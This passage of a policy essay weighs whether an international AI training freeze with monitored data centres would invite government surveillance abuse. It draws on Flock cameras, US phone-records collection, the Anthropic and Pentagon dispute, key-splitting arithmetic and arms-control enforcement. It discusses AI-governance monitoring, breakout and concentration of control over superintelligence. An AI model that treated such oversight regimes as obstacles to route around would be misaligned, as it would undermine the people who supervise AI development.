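Journalists, university researchers and local politicians did most of the correcting. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count of 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone. Flock said it was still gaining about ten cities for each one it lost. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that Texas and Florida significantly restricted use of the cameras.

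Flock cut the standard storage period for its license plate reader network from 30 days to seven and will require a case code for each search, except in emergencies, according to the Associated Press' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). Critics replied that police would still decide whom to search for, a decision they said judges should make. TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that Flock says it welcomes state regulation but opposes a warrant requirement.

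Residents have some power over Flock because their town can cancel its contract, but they would have no such power over inspections required by a treaty with China.

### The nearby plan without protections

Critics of a monitored halt can also argue that the people in charge would rationally choose to abuse the monitoring. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that for any plan that deals with the dangers of AI without concentrating power, there is another that differs only in giving more power to the people who carry it out. Because those people decide which plan to follow, the commenter said, they will choose the one that favours them. The commenter's example is Plan A without zero data retention for users' conversations.

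The argument is persuasive because the United States and China would negotiate the agreement. Each would want to hide its military and commercial secrets from the other, so blind verification of data centres would have two powerful defenders. But neither has much reason to care if the other government reads its own citizens' conversations. Both could drop the privacy protection for those conversations and still be sure that nobody was training forbidden models.

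Blind verification could even make the problem worse. Under Cankaya's design, foreign inspectors would see only verdicts, but the host government would keep the original traffic in an archive that might not otherwise exist.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised computing, the monitoring of AI training and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. A halt would give societies time to prepare institutions for superintelligence. To reduce abuse in the meantime, they suggest narrow legal mandates, control by several countries, and transparency. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance,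 inspects nuclear sites and restricts some publications.

This comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon and think its owners could control it. But Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control it, so rule by a small group is not their main fear. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would see the monitoring as a much more immediate danger than the ten rulers.

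The proposed safeguards are also weaker than they sound. Control by several countries protects citizens only if one of those countries objects when another abuses its powers, and the Executive Council in the MIRI draft starts with two members that each have a veto. A narrow mandate can be widened, as the telephone records programme's was when a court reinterpreted the word "relevant". Transparency seems the most useful of the three, because in all the cases above, governments changed course after outsiders learned what was happening.

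The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies instead on spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries, in public view. Someone replying on the plan's behalf agreed that very capable AI tends to concentrate power, but argued that a consortium of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than one global dictator.

Another commenter suggested that competition might protect privacy. If research were public and governments capped AI capabilities, companies couldn't sell much better models than their rivals, so they might compete on privacy instead. European governments might also want a shared AI service for state secrets and audit one another to check for spying. This is a better answer than good intentions because it gives powerful customers a reason to defend privacy. But the essay's writer doubted that foreign citizens could use a service built for European governments,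 and a state that wanted to monitor its people could block foreign providers. Public research would also reveal only how companies train models, not what an intelligence agency does with prompts.

Plan A's supporters argue more convincingly that governments can already obtain many conversations with AI. American authorities can compel a company to hand over records when they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. But one commenter observed that an official without a good reason would currently have to lie to the company to get records, whereas Plan A would give the government physical access. The company can go to court or tell the press, and removing it from the process would leave fewer parties able to refuse, when there are few already.

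The commenter's objection therefore shows that protections for citizens would need defenders outside the governments that run the agreement. But the commenter goes too far in claiming that officials would always drop these protections, since doing so might lose them allies or an election. The objection also applies without a halt, but supporters of a halt still have to explain why the new monitoring equipment would not make abuse easier.

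### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic sought assurances that the American government would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

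In upholding Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the majority of the appeals court accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

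Officials refused to promise explicitly that they would not conduct mass surveillance, which most Americans would not want them to do. The refusal does not prove that they were planning it. A government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding how the armed forces may use its software, and elected officials have a better claim to make that decision than a company does. But a monitoring agreement would require similar promises from them, with stronger enforcement.

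Officials could also use the majority's reasoning against independent safeguards. If a supplier's influence over its own product is a security risk, they could say the same about a university that audits their monitoring software or a foreign judge who has to approve their searches.

### Which safeguards would bind a government?

Most safeguards can catch careless or dishonest officials. Fewer would stop a government whose leaders had decided to misuse the system.

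Legal limits on use come first, because without them nobody can show that a new use is a misuse. A good limit lists the permitted purposes, overrides older laws and sets penalties. Singapore's 2021 amendment did all three, while the Illinois law lacked specific penalties. But a government with a majority can change its own law. A treaty would make that harder, but only if other members treated a breach of citizens' privacy as seriously as a hidden data centre.

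Deleting data leaves less for a future government to misuse. Flock's cut in its retention period from 30 days to seven removes about three-quarters of what police could search at any moment. Police can still keep data longer as evidence, and each agency decides how long to keep its search results. Courts can also override deletion. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The order applied to new conversations until September. Business customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

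It is also hard to prove that data is gone. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an outside check on Singapore's announcement. An auditor could use a memory-wiping test like Amodo's to confirm that a particular machine was empty, but the test could not rule out that someone had copied the data beforehand.

An expiry date means officials must ask for a power again if they want to keep it. Congress extended Section 215 several times with little public debate, but after the leak, an approaching deadline helped force the 2015 reform. Singapore's law had no expiry date and left a minister to decide when the systems were no longer needed, which took almost three years. Expiry dates are a poor fit for a freeze, because if the monitoring lapsed, the other side would assume cheating had begun. An agreement could avoid this problem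 by making data centre inspections permanent while requiring regular votes on powers over people, such as intercepts and the screening of prompts.

Courts can stop a government that obeys them, if they hear from both sides. The secret court that approved the telephone records programme normally heard only from the government. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone was monitoring them. The leak a few months later gave other plaintiffs proof that the government was collecting their telephone records. A court overseeing a freeze would therefore need a permanent advocate for the public, and people would need to be told, perhaps after a delay, that inspectors had looked at their data.

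Outside audits depend on good logs. Flock's logs included the reason for each search, but some users entered only "investigation" or "targeting". Several Washington cities refused to release their network audits, arguing that the reports were not public records because the cities had never reviewed them. Auditors who choose their own samples and can publish without permission would be harder to obstruct, though a government could still withhold records or dismiss the auditors.

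Published error rates would show how often a monitoring system flagged innocent people. A government could publish false figures, so independent testers would need to submit innocent requests and count the alarms. If 3,000 such tests produced no alarms, the testers could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate for requests of that kind was below about 0.1%. They would need about 18 million tests without an alarm to be equally confident that the rate was below one in six million, the level that would keep false alarms to a million a year. An agreement could require screening to stop automatically when the measured rate exceeded a limit, but somebody would have to enforce the stop.

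Compensation comes closest to O'Neill's example of the shop. Inspectors who wrongly searched someone's conversations or home would have to notify and compensate that person. If inspectors read the conversations of 10,000 innocent people a year, paying each person $1,000 would cost $10 million. That is too little to deter a government, especially since taxpayers would pay it. The duty to notify people might matter more, because 10,000 potential critics would learn what had happened.

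Splitting the key to an archive makes it harder in practice for a government to put the archive to other uses. Engineers can encrypt the archive and divide the key so that several people must cooperate to open it. In a simple version, there are three holders, and any two can open the archive. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. A holder learns nothing about the key from one point, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points fix the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the holders get the heights at the first three steps, which are 11, 15 and 19. Anyone with 11 and 15 can work back to 7. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that even the size of a holder's number reveals nothing about the key.

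The number of holders affects both security and convenience. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand and a 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper one.

| Holders needed to open the archive | Chance that an improper demand succeeds | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
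| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key holders to agree before the archive is opened looks like a good compromise, unless one government can put pressure on all five. The holders should therefore live in different countries and answer to different institutions, such as courts, parliaments and civic groups. Giving one share of the key to each of the US and Chinese governments would not be enough, because both might want the archive opened. A host government could also copy the data before it is encrypted, and preventing that would require guards or instruments outside its control.

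The best protection against misuse by a future government is to avoid collecting the data. A power meter can help inspectors detect secret training but is of little use against a journalist. Removing the fast network cables from a data centre restricts training without recording anyone's words. A system that records all prompts is much more tempting to misuse, however good the rules for access. So a freeze that relied on counting chips and switching off large data centres would be safer for citizens than one that kept all services running and screened how people used them.

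Even this protection is not permanent, since a government can install new equipment or change the software in a sealed facility. But it could not read conversations from before the change, and technicians, auditors or foreign inspectors might notice the work. A determined government could not overcome missing data or keys held abroad just by giving an order, so these would restrain it more than legal limits, deletion promises or compensation would. Courts, audits and expiry dates are also worth having, but they depend on officials who obey rulings and voters who can remove those officials.

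### Acting on the evidence

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting violations of an arms-control agreement is not enough to deter them, because a government considering cheating will also ask how the others would respond. Those governments might doubt the evidence, or decide that a confrontation would be worse than the violation.

In North Korea, for example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency reported North Korea to the United Nations Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the country's known plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors detected the problem.

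An AI agreement might allow far less time. A government that openly left it would still have the chips in its data centres and could resume training within days of expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping existing chips makes such a breakout faster. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the world would lose the AI services that a freeze is supposed to preserve.

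Plan A would deter a breakout by letting each side destroy the other's computing power. Critics contrast this threat with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. For AI, the warning might be a disputed judgement by experts about whether a training method was dangerous, and a president would have to decide on that basis whether to wreck a large part of both economies.

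Blind verification would also make it much harder to win other governments' support for sanctions, because a sealed facility would report only that "something is wrong." During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, by contrast, the United States showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites. The agreement could require the accused side to reveal more after such a report, and treat refusal as a violation, but each extra disclosure would weaken the privacy that had made inspections acceptable.

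Rules against misusing the monitoring need enforcement too. The Illinois audit found a violation of a law that sets no specific penalties, and nobody prosecuted Clapper for his answer to the Senate. An agreement could specify in advance the penalty for each kind of breach, including suspension for officials who misused data. Somebody would still have to impose the penalty on their own government or a nuclear-armed rival. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might have to either tolerate the risk of a covert project or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.
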